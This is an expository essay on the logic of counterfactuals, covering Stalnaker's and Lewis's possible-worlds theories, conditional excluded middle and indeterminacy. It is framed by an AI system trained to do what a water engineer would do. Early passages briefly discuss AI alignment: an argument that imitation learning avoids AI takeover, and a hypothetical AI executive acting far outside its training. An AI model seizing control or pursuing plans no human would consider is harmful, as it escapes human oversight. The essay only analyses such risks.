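# Counterfactuals and the question "What would this person do?"

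## The question and why imitation raises it

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case" or, about the past, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. Philosophers call A the antecedent and C the consequent. Courts use counterfactuals to apportion responsibility, and historians use them to estimate how much some commodity added to a country's growth. Alan Hájek gives both examples in his book-length draft *Most Counterfactuals are False* and adds that philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyze causation, knowledge and free action.

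Counterfactuals are hard to assess because their antecedents are usually false. Nobody struck the match, so nothing that happened shows whether it would have lit. The simplest logical treatment of "if" makes a conditional true whenever its antecedent is false. As W. V. Quine pointed out in 1950, this would make every counterfactual true, including "if I had struck this match, it would have turned into a frog". The best-known theories therefore use possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. Very roughly, the claim about the match is true if it lights in the relevant worlds where someone strikes it. The theories disagree about which worlds are relevant.

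Many counterfactuals are about what a person would choose, and some proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them. These proposals would have a system do whatever a certain person would do in its place. The imitation target is the behaviour that the designers want the system to match.

Instead of imitating a person, a system could work out what people value and then pursue that as effectively as possible. The usual worry is that if the inferred values are a little off, a strong optimiser will tend to find plans that exploit the error, and those may be plans no human would consider. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a bold case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction, so a system that took control and then let everyone die would be a very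 poor imitation of anyone. Training a system to imitate people well pushes it away from such behaviour.

### Three things the question can mean

Suppose a water engineer named Mara ran a town's supply for twenty years, and the logs hold thousands of her decisions, including how she handled burst mains, a diesel spill upstream, and a contamination alarm caused by a faulty probe. A system trained on those logs now runs the plant, with instructions to do what Mara would do. One night someone attacks the supply in a way nobody has seen before. The system can shut off the town's water, which leaves the hospital and the fire hydrants dry, or keep it running, which may poison people. Nobody ever asked Mara about such an attack, and nobody calls her that night, so the system has to work out for itself what she would do.

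Sometimes that question calls for a forecast, as it would if Mara were back at the desk on a night when the police expect the attack. If the attack comes, she will do one thing or the other, and any prediction of her choice will turn out right or wrong. If the attackers stay at home, the prediction is void. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought of conditional statements as bets in this respect. For example, someone might bet that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card is a heart, the bet is off.

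The question can also be about probabilities. Perhaps Mara would shut the water off with probability 0.8 and keep it running with probability 0.2. A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is called a policy, and we can ask how close the system's policy is to Mara's. No single decision of hers would refute the figure of 0.8. That figure could be a credence, which is somebody's degree of belief, such as how confident Mara's old deputy is that she would shut the water off. Or it could be a chance, which is an objective probability that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In that case it is a fact about Mara and that night, and the deputy's confidence can be too high or too low.

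Some questions about what a person would do concern an occasion that never came, as in "If they had rung Mara that night, she would have shut off the water." They didn't ring, and no later event will settle the claim the way an actual decision settles a forecast. Frank Ramsey discussed this difficulty in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. He wrote that for someone who is certain that the antecedent is false, the question "ceases to mean anything", unless that person takes it as a question about what some law or hypothesis implies.

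It is easy to confuse these meanings. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an artificial agent that picks up a red reward while one door is open. The analysts want to know whether it would also have picked up the red reward had the other door been open. They get 0.992 and round it to a yes. The question was about a choice the agent never made, but the answer is a credence computed from a model of what agents of this kind tend to do. The paper acknowledges that without prior knowledge of a suitable population of similar agents, an analyst cannot hope to make meaningful counterfactual claims about this one. Analysts of artificial agents can often rerun the episode in a simulator. That isn't possible with Mara, and none of the world's many other water engineers has faced this attack either.

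Describing the attack to Mara a week later also helps less than one might think, because she would then give a real opinion about an imaginary night. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström 2007), a thesis on medical decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves, warns against conflating preferences *for* hypothetical situations with hypothetical preferences. Mara's opinion is a preference of the first kind. It may be excellent evidence of what she would have done at the desk, but it is not the same as what she would have done.

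### Unknown and indeterminate

A question can be unanswered because nobody has found the answer or because none exists. Robert Stalnaker, one of the founders of the possible-worlds approach to conditionals, published two stories in 1984 that illustrate the difference, and Hájek quotes both.

Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs away with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee feels sure it landed heads and Tweedledum feels sure it landed tails, though neither has any evidence. One of them is right, even if they never learn which.

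Now suppose the thief takes the coin before the toss. The two have no other coin, so they argue about how it would have landed. They agree that the coin was normal and the toss would have been fair. Stalnaker thinks that this time we have little inclination to say one of them must be right. Unless some fact makes one of the two counterfactuals true, neither is true.

After the toss, the answer is merely unknown, because the coin landed one way or the other and the thief could still come back and say which. If nobody tossed the coin, the thief would have nothing to report. On Stalnaker's view, a claim about how the untossed coin would have landed is indeterminate, meaning that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Once a coin has landed, the chance of heads is 1 or 0, and a sensible person's credence stays at one half only because they don't know the result. For the untossed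 coin, the chance itself would have been one half, and a person who knows this is not missing any further fact about the result.

Both stories have a counterpart at the waterworks. If Mara faced the attack and made her decision, but a fire then destroyed the logs, there is a fact about what she did, though it is unknown. If she never faced the attack, perhaps there is no fact about what she would have done. But a coin may be a poor model for Mara. Stalnaker leaves room for a fact that would make one of the counterfactuals true, and there are more candidates for such a fact with a person than with a fair coin, such as her training, her habits and the way she handled the diesel spill. If these all point firmly one way, her answer may exist and just be hard to find. The coin looks like a better model if she would have been torn between the hospital and the poison.

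Hájek agrees that no fact favours heads, but he thinks the claim that the untossed coin would have landed heads is false rather than indeterminate, and he says the same of tails. He contrasts this with two people arguing over whether a bluish-green car is blue or green, where the colour is plausibly indeterminate. Someone who insists that the coin would have landed heads is more deeply confused, in his view, because the claim amounts to denying that the toss was a matter of chance.

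### The argument against a target

All this suggests an argument that "do what Mara would do" is an empty instruction on the night of the attack.

1. In situations no person has faced, counterfactuals about the person fix the imitation target.
2. Those counterfactuals have no determinate truth value.
3. A target without determinate truth values is no target.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, and the closest published argument comes from medical ethics. American courts have regularly judged whether a relative may consent to ending a patient's life support by considering what the patient would choose if competent, a rule called substituted judgment. Nagasawa (2008), in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, argues that the rule fails for patients who have never been competent. His main case is John Storar, a 52-year-old man with a mental age of about 18 months and terminal bladder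 cancer. Storar's mother went to court to stop his blood transfusions, and the trial judge agreed, reasoning that Storar would want this "were he able to make a decision". Under the rule, the mother's consent is valid only if that counterfactual is true. Nagasawa holds that its truth value is "indeterminable" and concludes that the rule cannot determine whether her consent is valid. His argument would contain nearly all of the three premises if a machine took the mother's place.

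But Nagasawa's reasons support premise 2 less than they first seem to. He points out that nobody can say what the nearest world with a competent Storar is like, and that Storar's life offers no evidence of how he would decide anything. Those are reasons to call the answer unknown, not indeterminate. The only consideration that bears on indeterminacy is that two worlds might be equally near to ours, with Storar consenting in one but not in the other. Even then, the result depends on the theory of counterfactuals, since Nagasawa concedes in a footnote that the claim would be false, not indeterminate, on David Lewis's account.

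Mara's situation is also better than Storar's. Nagasawa contrasts Storar with Brother Fox, an 83-year-old priest who fell into a coma during a hernia operation. Fox had earlier opposed using a respirator in a vegetative state when discussing another patient, and Nagasawa accepts that the counterfactual about what Fox would choose seems true. Mara left a long record of related decisions but said nothing about this one, so her case falls between theirs.

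Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, come closer to premise 3. They call the substituted judgment standard "indeterminate in content" and conclude that it offers the surrogate little or no guidance. But the gap they find is in the question, since "had the patient been competent" doesn't specify how competent, in what mood, or with which beliefs and values. The waterworks case has the same gap, because it doesn't specify whether the system should imitate Mara woken by the telephone at three in the morning or Mara with a day to think and a full laboratory report. Somebody can close that gap by choosing, preferably for a reason. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* (2009) faults existing repairs within possible-worlds theory on this score, saying they show too little understanding of the standard's moral point. Premise 2 concerns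 a gap that would remain after the choice. Even with the hour, the mood and the laboratory report specified, it might still be indeterminate what Mara would do, just as a full description of the coin and the toss does not determine how the coin will land.

Premise 1 looks the safest of the three. Wrigley reports in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making* that when critics pressed defenders of substituted judgment to explain what makes a surrogate's judgment valid, the defenders appealed to counterfactuals and possible worlds. In AI, Cohen and Hutter restate an argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky's that opens with the claim that learned imitation is the prediction of what actions a human would take, and they dispute only later steps. A system can also reach unfamiliar situations without an attacker. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a hypothetical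 AI chief executive that is trained on examples of good and bad business decisions and ends up trying something far weirder than any of them. The essay places the heart of the alignment problem in such cases, which fall outside the real and imagined situations about which people have even vague preferences. A designer could still resist premise 1 by making the target a policy, so that the system has to match Mara's probabilities and never needs one right answer, though it's fair to ask whether she has definite probabilities for a night like that.

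Premise 2 needs a small repair, because "false" is a determinate truth value. If Hájek is right about coins and the same is true of people, "she would have shut it off" and "she would have kept it running" are both determinately false, and the premise fails as worded. The designer still has no true answer, though, so the argument works just as well if we change premise 2 to say that neither answer is true and premise 3 to require a true one.

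As for premise 3, a target can be useful without settling every question. There may be a definite fact that Mara would not have added poison of her own, even if there is none about whether she would have closed the valves. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument requires only definite facts about what people would *not* do. Running the waterworks requires more, because the system has to shut off the water or leave it on, whether or not there is a fact about which Mara would have chosen.

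## Closest possible worlds: Stalnaker and Lewis

Whether there is a determinate truth about what Mara would do depends on what makes a counterfactual true. Most philosophers answer in terms of the possible worlds closest to ours, according to Hájek, who argues against this approach in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025). One standard version, from Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), uses a single closest world. The other, which Lewis first published in 1973 and restated in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), compares worlds and allows for ties. Both versions improve on simpler accounts of "if" that give plainly wrong results.

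### Why the simpler accounts fail

The simplest account treats "if" as the material conditional, which is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. Any conditional with a false antecedent is therefore true, including "if the match had been struck, it would have turned into a frog" when the match was never struck. The account also gets denials wrong. Anyone who denied "if the staff had asked Mara to approve a shut-off, she would have approved it" would be claiming that the staff did ask her.

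On a stricter account, "if A, C" is true when C holds in every accessible world where A holds. The accessible worlds are those that count as possible for the purpose at hand, such as the worlds that obey our laws of physics. In symbols this is $\Box(A \supset C)$, where $\supset$ is the material conditional and $\Box$ means "in every accessible world". The conditional about the frog is false on this account, because in many accessible worlds someone strikes the match and no frog appears.

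But the strict conditional is too strong. Suppose it is true that if I struck this match, it would light. On the strict account, the match lights in every accessible world where I strike it. In some of those worlds I soak the match in water overnight first, so it follows that if I soaked the match overnight and then struck it, it would light, which is false. Inferring "if A and B, C" from "if A, C" is called strengthening the antecedent, and any strict conditional allows it.

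Suppose we try to save the strict conditional account by excluding worlds with soaked matches from the accessible worlds. Then every strict conditional with the antecedent "I soaked the match and struck it" is automatically true, because no accessible world makes that antecedent true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent defenders of the strict conditional avoid this problem by letting the accessible worlds change with the context. Stalnaker and Lewis instead let the relevant worlds depend on the antecedent.

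### One closest world, or several

Stalnaker starts with a test, adapted from Ramsey, for deciding whether to believe a conditional. You add the antecedent to your beliefs, change whatever else you must to stay consistent, and consider whether the consequent is then true. To explain when a conditional is true, he replaces the adjusted beliefs with a possible world in which the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world.

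A selection function, $f$, does the choosing. It takes an antecedent $A$ and a starting world $w$, and returns one world, $f(A, w)$. Writing $A > C$ for "if A were the case, C would be the case", the truth condition is:

$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \text{ if and only if } C \text{ is true at } f(A, w).$$

The function must return a world where A is true. If A is true at $w$, it must return $w$ itself, because no other world is as much like $w$ as $w$ is. The choices for different antecedents must also fit a single ordering of worlds, so one world cannot rank ahead of another for one antecedent and behind it for a different one. If A is impossible, the function returns an "absurd world" where everything is true, and the conditional is trivially true.

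The rule about returning $w$ matters for forecasts. If the staff do ring Mara and she approves, then "if they rang her, she would approve" was true, however close she came to refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives the example of a fair coin that was flipped and landed heads. To some people, it sounds odd to conclude that if the coin had been flipped, it would have landed heads. Stalnaker and Lewis both accept the conclusion and attribute the oddness to how people use such sentences in conversation. So a single decision by Mara can settle a counterfactual about that occasion while showing very little about how firmly she was inclined to make it.

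Lewis does without a selected world. On his condition, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. With $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C$ for the counterfactual, $u \models A$ for "A is true at $u$", and $u \prec_w v$ for "$u$ is closer to $w$ than $v$ is", this becomes:

$$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C \text{ is true at } w \iff \exists u\,\big[u \models A \wedge C \ \text{ and } \ \forall v\,(v \models A \wedge \neg C \Rightarrow u \prec_w v)\big].$$

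Here too an impossible antecedent makes the counterfactual trivially true.

Both conditions deal with the soaked match. The match is actually dry, so in the closest worlds where I strike it, it is dry and lights. Worlds where I soak it first are further away, and we consider them only when the sentence mentions the soaking.

For the same reason, a chain of true counterfactuals can lead to a false conclusion. In Stalnaker's example, if J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist director of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian. In the closest world where Hoover is a communist, he is still an American, so the second counterfactual doesn't apply to the world where he is born a Russian.

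### Mara's answer in four worlds

Suppose the staff could have asked Mara to approve the shut-off, either by phoning her on the night of the attack or by waiting until the next day, but never did. She might be more willing to approve at night, when the town uses little water, than by day, when the hospital is busy. She could approve or refuse at either time, so there are four worlds to compare with the actual one. The table shows two possible orderings of them, with 1 for the closest.

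| World | When the staff ask | Mara's answer | Place, single closest world | Place, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-approve | At night | Approves | 1 | 1 |
| Day-refuse | By day | Refuses | 2 | 1 |
| Day-approve | By day | Approves | 3 | 2 |
| Night-refuse | At night | Refuses | 4 | 3 |

The ordering with a single closest world might apply if the deputy had already picked up the telephone that night, so that very little would have had to change for the call to go through. On this ordering, "If the staff had asked Mara, she would have approved" is true on both theories. Stalnaker's function returns night-approve, and Lewis's condition holds because night-approve is closer than either world where she refuses. Here too, strengthening the antecedent turns a truth into a falsehood. "If the staff had asked Mara by day, she would have approved" is false on both theories, because day-refuse is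 closer than day-approve.

Now suppose that night-approve and day-refuse tie for first place. On Lewis's condition, "if the staff had asked Mara, she would have approved" is false, because no world where she approves is closer than day-refuse. "If the staff had asked Mara, she would have refused" is false as well, because no world where she refuses is closer than night-approve. Stalnaker's function has to return one world all the same. If it returns night-approve, she would have approved, and if it returns day-refuse, she would have refused. One of the two claims is true, though nothing in the example settles which. (Stalnaker later called such pairs indeterminate.)

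This tie disappears once the question specifies the time. Both theories agree that she would have approved if the staff had asked at night and refused if they had asked by day, so a designer can break this sort of tie by choosing the hour. That doesn't help if a world where she approves at night ties with one where she refuses at night, as might happen if the same call could have gone either way. Lewis's condition then makes both claims about her answer to a night call false, so a system instructed to give the true one cannot do so.

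### Ties and endless approximations

Stalnaker's 1968 theory makes two assumptions about the ordering of worlds. One, the uniqueness assumption, rules out ties between worlds. Lewis rejects it with an example borrowed from Quine. If the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? Neither seems closer to the facts. The uniqueness assumption is associated with conditional excluded middle (CEM), the principle that either "if A, would C" or "if A, would not C" is true.

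The other is the limit assumption, which says that if A is possible, there is at least one closest world where A holds, so A-worlds can't keep getting closer without end. Lewis rejects this as well. His example, which begins "If I were over seven feet tall", works equally well for Mara. A world where she is 7 feet 1 inch tall is closer than one where she is 7 feet 2 inches, and one where she is 7 feet ½ inch is closer still. For any height over seven feet, there is a smaller one, also over seven feet, that is nearer to her real height, so there is no closest world where she is over seven feet tall.

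John Pollock and Kit Fine showed that the example causes trouble for Lewis himself. Hájek sets out a version of their argument, which goes like this:

1. For every whole number $n$, if Mara were over seven feet tall, she would be less than 7 feet $1/n$ inch. On Lewis's ordering each of these is true, because a world where she is slightly shorter than that is closer than any world where she is that tall or taller.
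2. If each of several things would be so if A were the case, then all of them together would be so if A were the case. So if Mara were over seven feet tall, she would be less than 7 feet $1/n$ inch for every $n$ at once.
3. If Mara were over seven feet tall, she would be over it by some amount, $\varepsilon$ inches, where $\varepsilon$ is greater than zero.
4. But for any such $\varepsilon$ there is a whole number $n$ with $1/n$ smaller than $\varepsilon$. So if Mara were over seven feet tall, there would be a contradiction.

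That could be true only if it were impossible for Mara to be over seven feet tall. Every counterfactual beginning "If Mara were over seven feet tall" would then be trivially true, however absurd its conclusion.

Lewis can avoid this problem by rejecting step 2. His condition lets us combine only finitely many consequents, so he can consistently accept each claim in step 1 and deny that all their consequents can be combined. However, many theorists find the infinite version of the rule as plausible as the finite one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the claims in step 1 certainly look as though they can't all be true. Hájek also changes the antecedent to "at least seven feet tall". The same ordering then makes it true that the person would be *exactly* seven feet tall, to infinitely many decimal places.

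Stalnaker replies to Lewis that in most contexts such tiny differences in length don't count towards closeness. That seems right for people's choices too. Take "if Mara had raised the chlorine dose that night". If every fraction of a milligram counted, she would have raised the dose by less than any amount we could name, which is not how engineers adjust doses. If we ignore differences that small, there can be a set of closest worlds again, and on Lewis's simplified condition the counterfactual is true when C holds at all the closest A-worlds. Lewis then differs from Stalnaker only in allowing ties.

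### What makes a world close

The places in Mara's table were stipulated, and neither truth condition specifies how to fill them in for a real case. Stalnaker leaves that to pragmatics, meaning roughly the speakers' purposes and context. In 1975 Fine published an objection that seems to rule out relying on ordinary judgments of similarity.

Even if President Nixon never pressed the nuclear button and there never is a nuclear war, it may still be true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. In one possible world where he presses it, the missiles fly and civilisation ends. In another, a small fault stops the signal and life goes on much as before. By any ordinary standard the world with the fault is more like ours, so Lewis's condition seems to make the counterfactual false.

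Lewis replies that ordinary similarity is the wrong relation. He starts with counterfactuals we are sure are true and looks for an ordering that makes them true. He assumes deterministic laws, so two worlds that obey them are either alike at all times or alike at none. He also assumes that the button works perfectly and nobody can stop the attack. Then he considers several ways for Nixon to press the button.

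In one kind of world, history matches ours exactly until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. Shortly afterwards he presses the button, and the holocaust follows. Lewis calls the firing a small miracle, because it breaks the laws of our world. Under determinism, a world where Nixon presses the button without any miracle has to differ from ours throughout the past. A third kind of world is Fine's, where a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. Nixon's act still leaves traces, such as his fingerprints, a click on a tape, and a slightly warmer wire, so this world matches ours only approximately afterwards. Removing all the traces would take a large miracle, made up of many different violations of law in many places.

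The world with one small miracle and a holocaust has to come out closest. Lewis gets that result by ranking what matters, from most to least important:

1. Avoid large miracles, the kind that break the laws in many places and many ways.
2. Make the region of perfect match with the actual facts as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local miracles.
4. Approximate match with the actual facts counts for little or nothing, even where we care about those facts a great deal.

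The world with the enormous clean-up does worse on the first criterion, and the world with no miracles does worse on the second. Fine's world ties with the holocaust world on both, but it needs an extra small miracle and gains only approximate match. Lewis isn't sure whether approximate match should count for a little or for nothing, because different examples seem to require different answers.

In everyday cases, the worlds ranked closest match the actual past until shortly before the time of the antecedent, depart from it as little as possible to make the antecedent true, and then follow the actual laws of nature. The short transition is necessary because the antecedent can take time to bring about. If a match is lying a foot from the box, for example, it has to be moved to the box before anyone can strike it.

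### Mara when the telephone rings

In Mara's case, the recipe holds fixed her twenty years at the plant, the diesel spill and everything she knew when she went to bed. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis describes closeness as a matter of match in particular facts and conformity to laws. Both are comparisons with the actual world, so evidence about the actual Mara bears on what she would have done.

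The ranking is much less help with her state of mind when the question reaches her. In the Nixon example, the person's decision is in the antecedent, and the machine launches the missiles whether he presses the button in a rage or by accident. Mara's decision is in the consequent, and the details of the call could change it. The deputy might ring at three o'clock or five past, sounding calm or frightened, and ask "Can I shut it off?" or "Can I leave it on?" A few extra neurons firing in his brain could produce any of these calls. Lewis accepts that the transition may go in a variety of ways, so there may be no true counterfactuals describing it in detail. The second item on his list might favour the later call, because that call preserves perfect match for five minutes longer, but that seems a poor reason to treat the answer she gives at five past three as the one she would give.

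Choosing the closest world gets harder when the change has to happen to Mara herself. The system is standing in for her at the desk, so perhaps the antecedent should be "if Mara had been at the desk that night". If she has retired, she would have needed a reason to come in. She might have suspected a problem at the plant, been unable to sleep, or missed the place, and each reason would put her in a different frame of mind at the controls. We would like to choose the world where she is more or less her usual working self, but that is approximate match, which comes last in Lewis's ranking and may count for nothing.

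We also can't use Lewis's own method to fix the ordering. He could work backwards from the holocaust because he and Fine agreed that it would have happened, but we are still trying to find out whether the counterfactual about Mara is true.

Adding detail to the antecedent helps, and if Mara's brain is deterministic, a complete enough description would settle her answer. But ordinary antecedents are nowhere near that complete. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington's observation that even in a deterministic world, supposing that you tossed a coin doesn't fix how it lands. You would have to suppose exactly how you tossed it.

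### Revising the past to fit

Keeping the past fixed can seem wrong. Lewis borrows a story from P. B. Downing about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. If he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is usually generous, would help. This second argument is called backtracking, because it revises the past to fit the antecedent. The phrase "would have to have been" is a common sign of it.

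Lewis thinks backtracking is legitimate in some conversations. But on what he calls the standard way of resolving the vagueness of counterfactuals, the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow swallows his pride. One practical reason to prefer this approach is that if we could revise the past without limit, we would rarely know enough to tell which counterfactuals were true.

The same thing can happen at the waterworks. Suppose the plant has a rule that staff may ring Mara at night only after the laboratory has confirmed poison in the water. On the night of the attack, the laboratory has confirmed nothing. Someone who backtracks will reason that if the staff had rung her, the laboratory would have to have confirmed poison, so she would have approved the shut-off. On the standard reading, the laboratory has still confirmed nothing. The deputy breaks the rule by ringing Mara, who hears about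 an unconfirmed attack and may well refuse to approve the shut-off.

A system that learns from Mara's logs could backtrack without anyone intending it to. If every night call in the logs followed a positive test, Mara will have approved nearly every time, and the system may learn to predict approval whenever the telephone rings at night. But on this night it has no positive test. The more relevant entry may be the contamination alarm that turned out to be a faulty probe, because Mara had to decide then before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

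## Must there be one thing the person would do?

When a world where Mara approves the shut-off ties with one where she gets exactly the same night call and refuses, Lewis counts both counterfactuals about her answer as false, while on Stalnaker's theory one of them has to be true. Stalnaker's theory has this result because it validates conditional excluded middle (CEM), the principle that either "if A, would C" or "if A, would not C" is true, whatever A and C are. In symbols:

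$$(A > C) \lor (A > \neg C)$$

CEM is stronger than the platitude it resembles, which is that Mara would have approved or refused if the deputy had rung. The platitude is true because, assuming she has no third option, she does one or the other in every world where he rings. Lewis accepts it but denies that there must be one particular answer she would have given.

### Why Lewis rejects the principle

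CEM follows from Stalnaker's 1968 theory. The selection function returns a single world where A holds. If C is true in that world, "if A, would C" is true, and if C is false there, "if A, would not C" is true.

This argument depends mainly on the rule against ties, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the limit assumption matters too. There could be an endless series of worlds where the deputy rings, each closer to ours than the one before, with Mara approving in one and refusing in the next. No two of these worlds tie, but for every world where she approves there is a closer one where she refuses, and vice versa, so both counterfactuals are false under Lewis's condition.

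Lewis's best-known objection is about ties and uses Quine's example of two composers, Bizet and Verdi. The world where both are French ties with the world where both are Italian, so Lewis's condition makes it false that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots, and also false that he would not have been. Hannikainen (2011), in *Might-counterfactuals and the principle of conditional excluded middle*, quotes the sentence in which Lewis denies both. According to Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, even Lewis concedes that the sentence sounds like a contradiction.

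### Indeterminate, or true and unknowable

Stalnaker replied in 1981 that the composers show only that closeness is vague. We could make a vague word like "bald" exact by choosing a number of hairs as the cut-off, and many choices would be reasonable. Each of these is a precisification, an admissible way of making the word exact. Under supervaluation, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. If a man has thinning hair, "he is bald" may well be indeterminate, but "he is bald or he isn't" is true because it is true wherever we put the cut-off.

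For counterfactuals, each precisification is a selection function that breaks the ties differently. In Mara's case, one function, $f_1$, returns the world where she approves, and another, $f_2$, returns the world where she refuses. "She would have approved" is true on $f_1$ and false on $f_2$, so it is indeterminate, and so is "she would have refused". But "she would have approved, or she would have refused" is true on both functions, because each function makes one half true. The whole sentence is therefore true outright, although neither half is.

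Mandelkern describes a third option, due to John Hawthorne. It borrows from epistemicism, the view that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, even if nobody can find out what it is. On Hawthorne's option, one of the two counterfactuals about Mara is true, but we don't know which and perhaps never could.

| Claim about the night call | Lewis: both false | Stalnaker: one true, indeterminate which | Hawthorne: one true, unknowable which |
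|---|---|---|---|
| "She would have approved" | False | Indeterminate | True or false, but nobody can tell |
| "She would have refused" | False | Indeterminate | The opposite of the line above |
| "She would have approved, or she would have refused" | False | True | True |
| "She would have given one answer or the other" | True | True | True |

The argument that Mara's answer is not a target works only if neither answer is true. Lewis and Stalnaker both accept that neither is true when there is a tie. Hawthorne doesn't, so on his view there is a target, but the system has no way to find it.

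Stalnaker's position may look like the sensible compromise, but it has an awkward feature. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, bring it out with an argument that goes like this in Mara's case:

1. She would have approved, or she would have refused.
2. So either "she would have approved" is true or "she would have refused" is true.
3. If either is true when nothing about Mara, the call or the laws of nature settles the matter, its truth is a primitive fact, one that rests on no other fact.
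4. So there are primitive facts about what she would have done.

Stalnaker accepts line 1 but wants to avoid the last line, so he has to block the move from 1 to 2, which Todd and colleagues call a "seemingly harmless application of classical logic". They still think supervaluation is the best way to defend conditional excluded middle (CEM).

### How people use "would"

Much of the case for CEM comes from ordinary speech. Suppose someone asks, "Would Mara have approved if you had rung her?" and the deputy answers, "No." Most listeners will take him to mean that she would have refused. "I doubt that she would have approved" also sounds much like "I believe she would have refused." Denying "if A, would C" seems to amount to asserting "if A, would not C". CEM predicts this, as long as the two conditionals can't both be true. On Lewis's account, the deputy's "no" is correct in the tied case,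 but the listener's conclusion that Mara would have refused is false.

Sentences about groups make a better test, because people rarely put "not" in front of a whole conditional. The linguist James Higginbotham's examples concern students who goof off, but we can use engineers. Suppose there are ten on the rota. Compare "none of them would have approved if the deputy had rung" with "all of them would have refused if the deputy had rung". These seem to mean the same. Writing $R_x$ for "the deputy rings engineer $x$" and $P_x$ for "$x$ approves", they have the forms

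$$\forall x\,\neg(R_x > P_x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x\,(R_x > \neg P_x).$$

The two claims differ only in the position of "not". Getting from the first to the second requires moving "not" inside the conditional, which CEM allows. Without CEM, it could be false that some engineers would have approved and also false that those same engineers would have refused.

People's confidence in counterfactuals also bears on CEM. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that, when asked how likely it is that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, most speakers say 50%. Presumably they would say the same about tails. The coin couldn't have landed both ways, so the probability that one of the two counterfactuals is true is the sum of the two, which gives this instance of CEM a probability of 1. Mandelkern adds weighted coins, for which the credences also add up to 1.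 If the weighting favours heads by two to one, the natural credences are 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, and if it favours tails by five to four, they are 4/9 for heads and 5/9 for tails. On Lewis's account, both claims about the fair coin are false, so anyone who knows the facts should give each a credence of zero.

Goodman's main argument in *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* (2016) is that when someone asks how a coin would have landed, we naturally reply "I don't know," which would be odd if there were nothing to know. He also thinks ordinary decisions presuppose conditional excluded middle, because we ask ourselves what would happen if we did something and whether it would be good or bad.

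### Other words that behave the same way

Todd and colleagues accept most of these observations about language but deny that they establish CEM. Many other words appear to swap places with "not" in the same way, and the matching principle is plainly wrong for those words.

With "think", for example, "I don't think Sam is at home" sounds like "I think Sam is not at home", and "no student thinks they passed" sounds like "every student thinks they failed". If these pairs really meant the same thing, everyone would have an opinion about everything. But a typical two-year-old doesn't think that Homer was a real person and doesn't think that he wasn't. "Want" works the same way, and there the same assumption would make indifference impossible. With "should", every act would be one that you should do or one that you should not do, so nothing would be optional.

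We can also make the appearance go away. Someone can coherently say, "It's not the case that you should eat pizza, and it's not the case that you shouldn't." Stressing the verb also helps. "I don't think you SHOULD eat pizza" leaves open that you may, and "none of the coins WOULD have landed heads" sounds less like "all of them would have landed tails" than the unstressed version does. We wouldn't expect this if CEM were built into the meaning of "would", although its defenders might reply that the stress changes "would" into "would definitely".

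Todd and colleagues sketch an explanation based on the question a speaker is answering. "Bob doesn't think that Sam is smart" normally answers the question of what Bob thinks about Sam's intelligence. That question presupposes that Bob has a view, so we infer that his view is unfavourable. Likewise, "it's not true that Mara would have approved" normally answers the question of what Mara would have done, which presupposes that there is something she would have done. Without that presupposition, we would no longer infer that she would have refused. They offer this as one possible mechanism among several, and say that linguists have not agreed on an explanation even for "think".

 

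An explanation of this kind accounts for the evidence about "not" at least as well as CEM does, but it accounts less well for the evidence about credence. Todd and colleagues say in a footnote that the credence argument deserves a careful response, which they leave to future work. The explanation also only partly accounts for Goodman's "I don't know". Someone who assumes that a hidden fact settles the toss will naturally say this, and Todd and colleagues think ordinary people may well make that assumption. It is harder to explain why someone who knows the toss is a matter of chance would say it too.

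### Duplicates that differ

Goodman thinks that CEM is valid, but he also shows that it has a consequence that is hard to accept. He starts from an example of Max Black's, in which the universe contains only two iron spheres, exactly alike, orbiting each other. Suppose one had been heavier than the other. By CEM, there is one sphere that would have been the heavier. So that sphere has a property that the other lacks, even though the two are alike in every physical respect.

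Black offered the spheres as a counterexample to the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that no two things share all their qualities. If CEM holds, the spheres differ in some quality, so his counterexample fails. The spheres would then be a counterexample to physicalism in the sense Goodman discusses, which requires things that are physically alike to be alike in every quality, at least in worlds like ours. It would also follow that facts about what would happen can differ where non-modal facts do not. And if it is vague which sphere would have been heavier, there is a vague difference between the spheres with no precise difference underlying it.

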